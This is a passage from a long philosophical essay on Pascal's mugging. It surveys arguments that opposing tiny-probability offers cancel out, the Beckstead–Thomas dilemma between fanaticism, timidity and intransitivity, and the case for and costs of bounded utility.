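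One commenter thinks the test would also excuse people from obeying a robber with a gun. The robber might shoot only those who hand over their wallets, but it is still sensible to obey. A defender replies that nobody could make an equally plausible case that the robber would do this. The defender is right about the robber, but the test then has to compare probabilities, and when the stakes are vast, "equally well" has to mean almost exactly equally probable.

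Another commenter doubts that the match can be so close. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always some reason to believe it. Even if this view is almost certainly wrong, Pascal shouldn't be completely sure that it is. Suppose he gives it one chance in a million, and that the mugger is twice as credible as the anti-mugger if it is right and equally credible if it is wrong. The mugger is then more credible by about one part in a million. With p around 10^-16, the difference in probability is about 10^-22, so any offer much above 10^22 days outweighs the wallet.

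Sanjay replies that because he invents the anti-mugger, he can make the reward for refusing large enough to outweigh any difference in probability. He thereby concedes that the two sides don't match, and his method would also rule out any act. A critic imagines a demon who will torture everyone on Earth if you give to an animal charity. The demon is very improbable, but anybody can make the torture bad enough to rule out the donation. The mugger could also respond to a better anti-mugger by improving his own offer, and neither would ever have to stop.

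A more modest defence is that Pascal could use the wallet for something else. He might need the money later for a real wizard, or the time to find a flaw in the simulation that would let him live forever. The larger the promised reward, the more such alternatives might be worth. A critic answers that the mugger can beat whatever expected value Pascal gives these alternatives. The critic then rules them out by supposing that the wallet holds a currency that only a luxury shop accepts. The defender says he would probably choose a one in 10 billion chance of 10^15 utils over a guaranteed util if he could be sure that the figure already took every doubt into account. He therefore treats cancellation as a reason to distrust the mugger's numbers.

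One of Sanjay's examples shows that a reversible argument can still be a good one. Cassie, who has made 100 specific predictions and been right every time, says that her country will probably explode and kill everyone. The country can be saved only if everyone stamps the correct foot at the same time, and stamping the wrong foot will destroy it immediately. She doesn't know which foot is correct. Sanjay thinks people should ignore a politician who wants everybody to stamp the left foot, since this is as likely to cause doom as to prevent it. But as a commenter points out, doom was already likely. If its probability is 80% when nobody stamps, stamping either foot reduces it to 50%. The arguments for the left and right foot cancel each other, but people still have a good reason to stamp one or the other.

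### Balance, ignorance and indeterminacy

People who say the possibilities cancel may mean that we know the two sides balance, that we have no reason to favour either side, or that it is indeterminate which side is ahead. These claims have different consequences for Pascal.

If he knew that the two sides balanced, he would have to refuse, since he would be giving up a happy day for nothing. But no one has shown that they balance, and even the ordinary consequences of our actions don't. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes which children they conceive and everything those children do. If the effects are independent, equal in size, and equally likely to be good or bad, the typical imbalance grows with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many effects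 leave an imbalance ten times as large.

Greaves argues that the expected values can balance even though the actual consequences don't. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. We have no reason to favour either story, so we should give them equal credence.

This relies on a principle of indifference, which can give contradictory results when there are several ways to divide up the possibilities. If Pascal considers only a reward for paying and a reward for refusing, each gets half his credence. If he considers this mugger rewarding payment, this mugger rewarding refusal and somebody else rewarding refusal, a reward for refusing gets two thirds. Greaves thinks a restricted version of the principle still holds, and that it clearly applies to exact counterparts like the two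 stories about the dictator.

If Greaves is right, Pascal must also refuse when he has no reason to favour either side. This deals with the stranger picked from the stadium crowd, who has promised nothing, and with typing QWERTYUIOP. It doesn't deal with the mugger, because his promise gives Pascal a reason to favour one side unless it is worthless as evidence. Greaves herself allows that an act may change the probability of an extremely unlikely effect in a definite way. She counts such effects as foreseeable, and foreseeable effects don't cancel.

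Indeterminacy may describe Pascal's situation better. The mugger's word is a reason to pay, the possibility of a test is a reason to refuse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves explores representing this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose that p exceeds q by 10^-17 on some of Pascal's functions, and q exceeds p by the same amount on others. Paying for 10^18 days is then 9 utils better than refusing on the first functions and 11 utils worse on the others. A larger promise makes paying better on the first and worse on the others, so the mugger can't create a reason to pay by naming a bigger number.

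But Pascal doesn't get a reason to refuse either. The most liberal rule Greaves considers permits an act unless some alternative is better on every function, so Pascal may keep the wallet or hand it over. A stricter rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on even one function, so it would forbid both.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose a way to decide despite indeterminacy. Roughly, you set aside, or "bracket", the beneficiaries for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and decide based on the rest. In their example, one donation would save a child from malaria, which is worth 10, and another would grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. The effects on future generations are so uncertain that saving the child has a total expected value of anywhere from −60 to 15, compared with 6 for the wish. Bracketing future generations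 leaves a comparison of 10 to 1, which favors saving the child.

In the same way, the target of Yudkowsky's mugger could set aside the 3^^^^3 people and keep the five dollars. In Bostrom's version, Pascal himself would both lose the wallet and gain the happy days, but Kollin and colleagues suggest that one could divide a life into short episodes and bracket some of them.

A drawback of bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. An agent with such rankings might accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Kollin and colleagues answer that a version of bracketing designed for sequences of choices avoids this.

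Bracketing also helps only if Pascal's probability functions differ on which choice makes the happy days more likely. If paying raises the probability of the happy days by at least some fixed amount on every function, however small that amount is, a large enough promise will make paying better on all of them.

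## If the probabilities stand, what does refusing commit us to?

Suppose that paying does make the happy days more likely, and that Pascal's credence is still 10^-16 after every correction. He can still keep his wallet, but he has to explain what is wrong with paying when he agrees that it has the higher expected utility. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every answer has an unwelcome consequence. The argument doesn't assume that expected utility is the right rule, so Pascal can't avoid it just by rejecting that rule.

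### Fifty thousand small trades

In their story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with a probability of 0.999. This seems a great improvement for a tiny risk, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of about 0.998, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

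Similar trades can lead Pascal to the mugger's offer. He starts with the one happy day his wallet is worth to him, and each trade multiplies the number of days by ten and cuts the probability by 1%.

| Trades accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Happy days if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 10 |
| 69 | about 1 in 2 | 10^69 |
| 459 | about 1 in 100 | 10^459 |
| 1,375 | about 1 in a million | 10^1,375 |
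| 3,666 | about 1 in 10^16 | 10^3,666 |

Suppose each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Then the last ticket is better than the first, and Pascal should give up a certain happy day for one chance in 10 quadrillion of 10^3,666 days, which is the mugger's offer with a larger payoff.

The trades don't show that Pascal should accept the 10^18 days that Bostrom's mugger offered. If 3,666 trades led to 10^18 days, each would add only about 1.14% to the days in return for the 1% cut in probability, and a slightly cautious person could reasonably decline that. But the mugger can offer more days, so this defense would not protect Pascal's wallet for long.

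The argument also works for threats like the one in Yudkowsky's version. *Why I'm a fanatic* starts with the certainty that 100 people will be tortured. A 99.9999999% chance that 100,000 people will be tortured is surely worse, and a slightly smaller chance of 100 million is worse still. After enough of these steps, a tiny risk of an enormous harm is worse than the certain torture of 100 people.

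Pascal has three options. He can accept the last ticket, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). He can refuse some trade however many days it offers, which is timidity. Or he can say that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means giving up transitivity. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops.

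### Refusing one of the trades

Most people who reject the mugger's offer would presumably stop somewhere in the middle of the table. Someone who limits utility stops when the days on offer are worth nearly as much as any number of days could be, and someone who ignores tiny probabilities refuses the first trade that would take the chance below their threshold. Pascal doesn't have to know where he would stop. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, allows that the threshold might be unknown or vague, and concedes that some people will find refusing a trade less counterintuitive than accepting the final gamble.

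Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show that refusing is worse than it looks. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing a golden ticket that saves 1,000 lives, and you wouldn't reduce that chance to 9.9% to save any number of lives. Somebody offers to change the prize so that the golden ticket saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is plainly better, since if you win, you will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst you will save one fewer. The next change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998.

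After 1,000 adjustments, the golden ticket saves 10^1,003 lives 99% of the time and nobody the other 1%. You now have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, which is the kind of trade you said you would refuse. To be consistent, you have to reject one of the adjustments, although each multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten and puts only one life at a one-in-1,000 risk.

Wilkinson objects that refusing can make Pascal's choice depend on the scale of the deal. Suppose Pascal wouldn't give up one happy day for a 10^-16 chance of any number of happy days, but would give up one happy second for the same chance of some reward. Multiplying both the second and the reward by 86,400 turns the second into a day, so he now refuses, although the odds and the proportions are the same. Pascal counts every happy day as equally valuable, so he can't justify this as a buyer of apples could, by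 saying that the hundredth is worth less to him than the first.

If Pascal would refuse however little money the mugger asked for, then somewhere between 10^-16 and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no number of days of happy life at the lower one is better than a single second at the higher one. He would have to tell these two probabilities apart, which takes more precision than anyone has.

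The philosopher Christian Tarsney prefers a middle position. According to the *Summary* of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks people who dislike fanaticism should accept that some gambles are neither better nor worse than the sure thing, nor equally good. Pascal could then pay or refuse without making a mistake. This is more comfortable than flatly refusing, but it still means that at least one of the 3,666 trades is not an improvement, because if they all were, transitivity would make the last ticket better than the first.

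### Accepting every trade but not the result

If Pascal gives up transitivity, he can agree that all the trades are improvements and still prefer his wallet to the mugger's gamble. This works against Bostrom's mugger, who presents the gamble as a single offer, but another mugger could offer the trades one at a time. As *Why I'm a fanatic* points out, someone who accepts each trade ends up with the fanatical gamble, whether or not he accepts transitivity.

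Once Pascal has the last ticket, he would rather have his original day back, so he should be willing to pay a small fee for the exchange. He would then be where he started, minus the fee, and the mugger could begin again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off for certain. Pascal could avoid it by deciding in advance to stop at some point, but at that point he would be refusing a trade he considers an improvement.

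Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, argue that "better than" isn't always transitive. Wilkinson thinks the most compelling of these arguments depend on there being several kinds of value whose weights may vary between comparisons. Pascal only counts happy days, so it is harder to see how 3,666 improvements could add up to a loss. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity either, but they think it would be fair to take the idea more seriously because of their paper, which raises new problems for the other two options and none for this one.

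### The case for paying

Russell's Pascal has no regrets. When Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers will take his wallet again tomorrow, he is delighted at the prospect of another surplus. He still has the same values and follows the same rule he applies to insurance or a coin toss, so he sees no reason to make an exception just because the probability is small.

Arnauld gets Pascal to consider that he may be misjudging the odds. Suppose that half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^-20 chance, and that Pascal can't tell them apart. The average chance is about 5 × 10^-17, so an offer of 10^18 days is worth about 50 utils instead of 100. He should still pay. Allowing for error changes how much a mugger has to promise, but Arnauld admits that some promise will always be enough.

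Being unsure about fanaticism might not help either. Suppose Pascal is 99% confident that there is a limit to how much happy days can be worth, and gives the other 1% to the view that there isn't. If he treats this like any other uncertainty and maximises expected utility across the two views, his overall utility is a weighted sum of a bounded function and an unbounded one, so it is unbounded. A large enough promise will therefore persuade him to pay. Beckstead and Thomas say this could also be seen as an objection to handling uncertainty about values this way. Pascal could instead act on whichever view he finds most credible.

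A common defence of maximising expected utility is that it works well in the long run, because the average result of many similar bets is very likely to be close to the expected value. But Pascal could not make enough bets for this to help him. If he met one mugger a night, he would wait an average of about 27 trillion years for the first payout. Wilkinson accepts that someone who cares about how his own life goes has some reason to refuse such bets, and he defends fanaticism only for moral value, where many people's choices contribute to the total. But averaging works only if the bets are largely independent. If there are no Operators of the Seventh Dimension, every payment to a mugger who claims to be one is wasted, however many people pay.

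### Numbers nobody can picture

People who would pay also have an explanation of why paying seems so foolish. We are bad at responding to the size of a number, a bias called scope insensitivity, so saving a vast number of people can feel much the same as saving far fewer. Most of us think of both 10^18 days and 10^3,666 days as just "a very long time" and don't feel the difference that is supposed to make up for the long odds.

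We are no better with small probabilities. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If we instinctively treat 1% as zero, we will certainly treat 10^-16 as zero. Beckstead and Thomas add that in real life anyone offered such a gamble would wonder about tricks, hallucinations and faulty evidence, and that these suspicions may affect our judgement even when the example rules them out.

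This weakens the case against paying, but it also weakens the argument from the trades. By the 2,000th trade, Pascal is swapping 10^1,999 days for 10^2,000, and he can't picture either number. If he shouldn't trust his feeling that the final gamble is absurd, it isn't clear why he should trust his feeling that this trade is a bargain. The defender can reply that the early trades involve ordinary numbers and the later ones follow the same pattern, but the timid person disputes that the pattern continues for ever.

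Some fanatical choices seem absurd even when there is no trick to suspect. Kosonen imagines Satan offering Pascal a toss of a heavily biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create a million times Graham's number of happy planets. Graham's number is far too large to write out even as a tower of powers. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. The probability of getting even one head over the next billion years is one in Graham's number. Pascal knows the odds exactly and accepts, although the result will almost certainly be torment for everybody.

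Kaczmarek reads Bostrom's dialogue as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a theory must be wrong because it implies something absurd. This seems a reasonable way to treat Pascal's decision. We accept expected utility partly because it agrees with our judgement about coin tosses and insurance, so a clear judgement that it gets the mugging wrong should count against it. How much depends on how bad the alternatives are.

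### Does the payer have a sum to rely on?

Applying expected utility theory consistently may not even lead Pascal to pay. De Blanc's theorem implies that neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility once he considers every computable possibility.

The payer could avoid infinite sums by relying on the trades, which compare simple tickets, but would still face a version of the St. Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism leads to one without assuming expected utility. A fanatic would give up any prize for a one in two chance of some larger prize, give up that chance for a one in four chance of a still larger one, and so on. Combining all these chances produces a single game that, like the original, is better than any prize it can award.

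*Why I'm a fanatic* attributes this to the mathematics of infinity, in which an average can be greater than every number averaged. A commenter doubts that one can separate fanaticism from this mathematics. The principles that support fanaticism in finite cases have infinite versions with much the same justification, and those versions imply that utility is bounded. Making an exception for infinite cases therefore weakens the argument for applying the principles to the mugger.

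Infinite rewards also give a fanatic a reason to refuse this mugger. If a tiny chance of enough happy days is better than any sure reward, the same chance of endless happy days must be better still. With one further assumption, Beckstead and Thomas derive that any increase in the probability of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs every finite good. The mugger has told Pascal that his powers are finite. If putting the 10 livres in a church collection box would make eternal bliss even slightly more likely than giving them to the mugger would, Pascal should give them to the church, however many happy days the mugger offers.

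## Does a limit on utility stop the mugger, and what does it cost?

A church's offer of eternal bliss can beat the mugger's offer only because Pascal assigns eternal bliss infinite utility. If his utility had a finite upper limit, neither offer could be worth more to him than that limit, and he could compare both with the value of his wallet.

Suppose that no outcome improves on Pascal's present situation by more than M utils. An offer he believes with credence p then adds at most p × M to his expected utility, whatever the mugger promises. If his wallet is worth c, he should refuse whenever

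p × M < c

Let the limit M be 10^6 utils, or about 2,700 years of happy days at one util each. At a credence of 10^-16, no promise can be worth more than 10^-10 utils, while handing over the wallet loses 1 util. The mugger could still get something, but only up to the value of about nine millionths of a second of happiness. As Kosonen observes, someone with bounded utility will always give up a little for a chance of reaching the limit, but a single offer can't take everything he has.

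A limit only helps if it is low enough.

| Limit M, in utils | Most that any promise can be worth at a credence of 10^-16 | Credence below which Pascal always keeps his wallet |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^-10 | one in a million |
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | one in a trillion |
| 10^16 | 1 | 10^-16 |
| 10^20 | 10,000 | 10^-20 |

In the last row, Pascal hands over his wallet, as he did in Bostrom's dialogue. He would also pay under the lowest limit if his credence rose far enough. If the mugger tore open the sky and Pascal came to believe the offer had a one in 1,000 chance of being real, it could be worth up to 1,000 happy days. Paying seems right in that case, and this result doesn't require Pascal to have a prior of one in a googolplex.

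Utility doesn't have to stop suddenly at the limit. One function that approaches it gradually is

u(x) = M(1 − e^(−x/M))

where x is the number of happy days. On a graph, the curve starts by rising one util per day, bends as x gets close to M, and then runs almost flat just below the limit. With M at 10^6, it has these values:

| Happy days | Utility | Value of one more day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999.5 | 0.999 |
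| 30,000 (about 82 years) | 29,554 | 0.97 |
| 10^6 | 632,121 | 0.37 |
| 10^7 | 999,955 | 0.00005 |
| 10^18 | just under 10^6 | practically 0 |

Over an ordinary lifetime, this Pascal is hard to tell apart from one who counts every happy day equally. They differ on a series of trades that each multiply his days by ten and cut the probability by 1%. He accepts the first seven, which bring him to 10^7 days with a probability of about 93%, and refuses the eighth, showing the timidity that every limit on utility involves.

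### Limited value or caution about risk

Pascal could mean two things by a limit. He might think that extra happiness eventually adds almost no value, so that a life of 10^18 happy days is hardly better than one of 10^7. Or he might think that the longer life is a hundred billion times as good, but that he shouldn't gamble on a tiny chance of getting it. In that case the limit applies to his utility function, which describes how he gambles, and there is no limit to how good his life can be.

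Kosonen discusses a suggestion by the philosopher John Broome that would make these the same. Broome suggests that calling two improvements equally large may mean only that they balance when we weigh them across possible outcomes, so that a 50% chance of gaining one makes up for a 50% chance of losing the other. If so, nobody can be cautious about well-being itself, because well-being is the quantity whose expected value a sensible gambler maximises. Someone who thinks we can measure well-being in another way can still distinguish the two.

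The mugger gets nothing in either case, since the decision depends only on p × M, but Pascal has to justify the two limits differently. If value itself is limited, he has to explain why a happy day in the far future is worth so much less than one next week. If the limit comes only from his attitude to risk, he has to defend being so cautious that he prefers a certain 10^7 days to almost any chance of 10^18.

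### Reasons that don't mention muggers

There is a case for bounding utility apart from the mugging. Kosonen calls bounded utility the orthodox view in decision theory, because the usual axioms imply it. One of these, Continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. If utility is unbounded, X can be a St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility, Y a happy day and Z nothing. Any chance of playing the game, however small, also has infinite expected utility, so no gamble between X and Z is worse than Y, which violates Continuity.

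A participant in the discussion *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* objects that the best-known theorem of this kind, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, doesn't require a limit on utility. This is true if every gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, but the limit follows once the axioms also cover gambles like the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many. Pascal can't easily exclude such gambles, since he can't list everything that might happen if he hands over his wallet.

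The forum essay *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, who showed that a bookmaker can exploit anyone with unbounded utility. A simplified version uses a fair coin that someone tosses until it lands heads. The bookmaker offers an endless series of bets, with these payoffs in utils:

| First heads | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
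| Toss 1 | −1 | | | | −1 |
| Toss 2 | +3 | −4 | | | −1 |
| Toss 3 | | +9 | −10 | | −1 |
| Toss 4 | | | +21 | −22 | −1 |

Each bet is favourable. The first has a 1/2 chance of losing 1 util and a 1/4 chance of winning 3, so its expected value is 1/4 of a util. The second bet's expected value is 1/8. But someone who accepts every bet loses 1 util, whichever toss is the first to land heads. The stakes more than double with each bet, so the bookmaker can't continue the series against someone whose utility has a limit.

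McGee grants that nobody has time for infinitely many bets, but he would find it surprising if people could be rational only because they make finitely many choices. One reader of the essay objects that some series have no sum, and nobody concludes from this that there is a largest integer. The table behaves like Mennen's alternating series, since adding by columns gives a gain and adding by rows gives a loss.

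Another reader would keep utility unbounded and restrict the probabilities instead. If each planet in the universe is worth 1 util, and the chance of there being exactly n planets is 2^-n, the expected utility is 2 even though the number of planets has no upper limit. A bookmaker who offered vast numbers of planets would then almost certainly be unable to deliver them. The essay's author replied that this requires a very strange prior, one that penalises large numbers for being large. De Blanc's theorem supports the reply, because a complexity prior doesn't penalise large numbers nearly enough.

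### Does anyone value lives in proportion?

In his essay against the leverage penalty, Mennen also argues against the Linear Utility Hypothesis, his name for the assumption that a happy life, or a planet full of them, always adds the same utility, whatever else exists. Much of the literature on Pascal's mugging takes this for granted, but Mennen thinks almost nobody's preferences fit it.

His main example offers a choice between two futures. In one, humanity is certain to grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. In the other, it has a 10% chance of reaching 10^102 people and a 90% chance of going extinct at once. If utility is proportional to the number of people, the gamble is worth 10^101 lives, ten times as much as the certainty. Mennen expects nearly everyone to choose the certainty. The example involves no tiny probabilities, so the usual replies to the mugger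 don't help someone who wants to keep the hypothesis and decline the gamble.

One reader answered that extinction is a disaster and should have a negative value of its own. A penalty of more than 10^101 lives would reverse the choice. But if both populations were a thousand times larger, the gamble would again have the higher expected value unless the penalty were well above that threshold. Another reader, who was inclined to take the gamble, suspected that people ignore the hundredfold difference between the populations because the exponents 100 and 102 look nearly equal.

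In another of Mennen's examples, you choose between living out your remaining years normally and reliving next year over and over, losing your memory of it each time. Even if next year will be better than your average year, he expects you to prefer the normal life. People care about how their experiences fit together as well as how good each one is.

The hypothesis gets some of its appeal from smaller cases. For example, saving 20,000 birds seems worth ten times as much as saving 2,000. Mennen points out that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so we can infer little from such cases about choices that affect most of what exists.

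His examples count against proportionality, but they don't establish a limit. If the value of a population were the square root of its size, the two futures would tie at 10^50, and with a logarithm the certain one would be worth far more. Neither function is bounded, so a big enough promise would still make Pascal pay. Mennen gets the limit from the mugging itself. For someone who maximises expected utility, having unbounded utility means that for any probability above zero, some reward would be large enough to justify paying. Anyone who maximises expected utility and would refuse every such offer therefore has bounded utility. The limit is a good description of people who refuse, but it gives a fanatic no reason to do the same.

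*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* offers a reason that doesn't depend on the refusal. When its author tries to imagine a perfect world, each improvement adds less than the one before, as if approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paperclips would not have this experience, because each extra paperclip would be as good as the last. A commenter wonders whether the feeling merely reflects how quickly people get used to pleasures, and is especially doubtful about misery, which may have no worst point.

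### Close to the ceiling

Once Pascal's utility is close to the limit, a slight change in probability outweighs an enormous gain in happy days. With the curve above, he would prefer 10^7 happy days for certain to a 99.99% chance of 10^18, because the certain days are worth 999,955 utils and the gamble is worth at most 999,900.

This looks worse when other people's lives are at stake. Kosonen describes a choice, which she credits to Beckstead and Thomas, between two bets on one coin. The first brings a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second brings many more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. Suppose total value follows the same curve, with a limit equivalent to 10 billion happy lives. Once heads brings 400 billion lives, any number of further lives adds less value than two minutes of one person's happiness. The second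 headache outweighs that, so the first bet is better, even if the second would bring a googolplex of happy lives.

A defender can reply that a world so near the limit already has almost all the good there could be, but the people who would miss out on those lives would have none of that good.

A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* predicts that anyone who came near the limit would care less and less about each new thing until they reached "utility death". They would still have reason to act, because a curve that never quite reaches its limit always leaves something to gain. But they would have almost a million utils to lose, so they would give up their remaining ambitions to avoid even trivial risks.

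### Threats need a floor

The limit discussed so far is an upper limit on utility, which stops a mugger who promises rewards. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat, which works as well as ever if there is no limit to how bad things can get.

The curve above makes a threat much more effective. Below zero, the curve gets steeper the further down Pascal goes, but he needs it to flatten out. Suppose the mugger threatens him with 40 million days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good. If Pascal counted every day equally, his expected loss would be 4 × 10^-9 utils, and he could ignore the threat. With the curve, his expected loss is about 23 million utils, more than any amount of happiness could be worth to him.

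Pascal therefore needs a floor as well. He could mirror the curve below zero, so that each further day of misery counts for less than the last. This stops threats in the same way, but it creates the reverse of the headache problem. Kosonen's counterpart compares two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, tails gives one person a lollipop and heads creates a large number of unhappy lives. In the second, tails gives two people a lollipop and heads creates a much larger number of unhappy lives. Close enough to the floor, the extra lollipop outweighs an equal chance of any number of additional unhappy lives.

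Many people who accept a limit on utility are reluctant to accept its implication that one more victim's suffering in a catastrophe barely counts when so many others are suffering too.

### How were the ancient Egyptians doing?

If total value has a limit, the value of adding a life depends on how much good there already is, including in places and times we can't affect. Philosophers call a version of this problem the Egyptology objection, because such dependence would make research into the lives of ancient Egyptians relevant to whether we should have children. It is best known as an objection to judging populations by their average well-being. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise it against a view that adds up the averages of successive generations, which also lets intuitively irrelevant lives affect the value of a new one.

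The exponential curve avoids part of the objection. If Pascal knows how much good exists elsewhere, adding it shrinks the value of every option by the same factor, so his choices stay the same. But this curve has no lower limit. If utility is limited at both ends, even a known amount of good elsewhere affects his choices, because he will turn down an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount when he is near the upper limit and accept it when he is near the lower one.

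An uncertain background causes trouble for the exponential curve too. Take the limit of 10 billion lives again, and suppose historians are 90% confident that the past contained 400 billion happy lives and give a 10% chance to its having contained only one billion. You can choose between two policies:

- The first adds a trillion happy lives if the past was splendid, and otherwise does nothing.
- The second adds one happy life if the past was mediocre, and otherwise does nothing.

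The trillion lives would add to a total already near the limit, so they are worth less than a ten-millionth of a life. The single life is worth about 0.9, or 0.09 after multiplying by its 10% chance. Under the limit, a 10% chance of one life is therefore worth more than a 90% chance of a trillion. Kosonen gives the general form of this case, again from Beckstead and Thomas.

A thought experiment posted online in 2012 turns the uncertainty into a new mugging. In it, a man's utility can't exceed 100. A billion years of fun are worth 80 utils to him, a googol years 99, and 4^^^^4 years almost 100. He has already lived 4^^^^4 years when a stranger tells him that this is an illusion, and that he is really a billion years old and living in a simulation. For five dollars, the stranger offers to extend his life to a googol years. The stranger is surely lying. But the man pays, because the offer gives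 him a chance of gaining 19 utils and nothing else he could do with five dollars would noticeably change his utility.

This is milder than Bostrom's mugging, because by the victim's own standards the five dollars were nearly worthless. A more serious version came up in the discussion that followed. Carl Shulman suggested reserving some utility for each successive scale of achievement, from a happy human lifespan up to infinite life, so that Pascal would never miss an easy win. The post's author accepted the idea and recognized that, after the ordinary gains, such a person would devote nearly all his resources to tiny chances of reaching the next scale, for example by trying to break out of a simulation that he had no evidence he was in.

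One remedy is to ignore the past and measure each choice only by the difference it makes. *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* raises a worry about this. Someone who judges each lottery ticket separately might buy a hundred for a penny each. Judged together, the tickets could be worth less than a dollar to him, because with bounded utility a second win adds less than the first. He would then sell them all for a dollar and be back where he started. The author wasn't sure the example worked, but if the tickets were worth enough less than a dollar, the buyer could offer 99 cents and profit each round.

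A view that avoids adding up lives may not resist the mugger either. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that when there are enough people whom our choices don't affect, many views that reject simple addition come to agree with some view that accepts it. One such view ranks populations by their average well-being, which has a limit if each person's well-being does. If losing his wallet takes one happy day from Pascal, then in a world of 10^30 people it lowers the average by 10^-30 of a day. If the mugger promises enough happy people to raise the average by a whole day, even a 10^-16 chance of this far outweighs the loss.

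### Better for Alice, worse overall

Kosonen proves that a limit on total value conflicts with a principle called ex ante Pareto. Under this principle, one option is better overall than another if, before anyone knows how the gamble will turn out, its prospects are at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

Her proof assumes that a population is better when it contains more total well-being, and that the best gamble has the highest expected overall utility. Overall utility always rises with total well-being, but it has a ceiling and a floor. She argues that it can't rise in proportion to well-being, because there might be any number of people. Even if physics limited that number, the limit would probably be far too high to keep tiny probabilities from dominating.

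The simplest conflict involves one person, Alice, who is neutral about risks to her well-being. A gamble with a slightly better average than her present life is good for her, but it can count as worse overall under a utility function that flattens as it approaches its limit. The conflict would not arise if Alice were exactly as risk-averse as that function implies.

Alice's caution about risk doesn't protect her once other people are involved. Suppose that overall utility at positive totals follows the exponential curve with a limit of 100, and that Alice judges her own prospects by the same curve. She has a well-being of 10 and can gamble it on a coin toss that would leave her with either 25 or 0. The gamble is better for her, because it is worth 11.1 utils to her and declining is worth 9.5. Now add a group of people whom her choice doesn't affect. If the coin lands heads, they have wonderful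 lives with a total well-being of 300. If it lands tails, their lives are neutral and add nothing to the total.

| | Heads: total well-being (utility) | Tails: total well-being (utility) | Expected overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gambles | 325 (96.1) | 0 (0) | 48.1 |
| Alice stays put | 310 (95.5) | 10 (9.5) | 52.5 |

The gamble is better for Alice and makes no difference to anybody else, yet it is worse overall. Her gain would come in a world where total utility is already near its limit, so it adds only 0.6, while her loss would come in a world with no well-being but hers.

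No other choice of curve avoids the problem. Suppose Alice could take an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of well-being. If taking it were at least as good overall as declining, however much well-being other people had, each further step up would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility could have no ceiling. If declining were always at least as good, utility could have no floor. With both limits, whether the gamble is better overall must depend on how much well-being other people have. Whether it is better for Alice doesn't depend on that, so in some cases the verdict for Alice and the overall verdict conflict.

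The result bears on the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi showed that if individual and overall value both follow expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With no maximum population, such a sum can grow without limit, so anyone who values total well-being but puts a limit on utility has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

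This is a serious drawback for the target of Yudkowsky's mugger, who has to put a limit on the value of other people's lives. Bostrom's Pascal doesn't face it, because the happy days he might win would all be his own. Some people may not mind the drawback, since it isn't obviously wrong to be more careful with Alice's well-being in a world that has little else.

### How high should it be?

Any particular limit looks arbitrary. In *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant complains that nothing determines where the limit lies, and that the mugging still works if it is high enough. A limit that is too low also gives bad results. Suppose that n people living good lives have a value of 1 − 1/n². Ten people for certain are then worth 0.99, and a 90% chance of any larger number is worth at most 0.9. Someone with this function would sacrifice all but ten of 3^^^3 people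 to remove a 10% risk of losing everybody.

A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects that a limit on utility low enough to affect real decisions resembles ordinary scope insensitivity, while nobody could tell a limit as high as Yudkowsky's numbers from no limit. The author places the limit far, but not wildly far, above anything he hopes humanity will achieve, and says he never meant the idea to guide practical choices.

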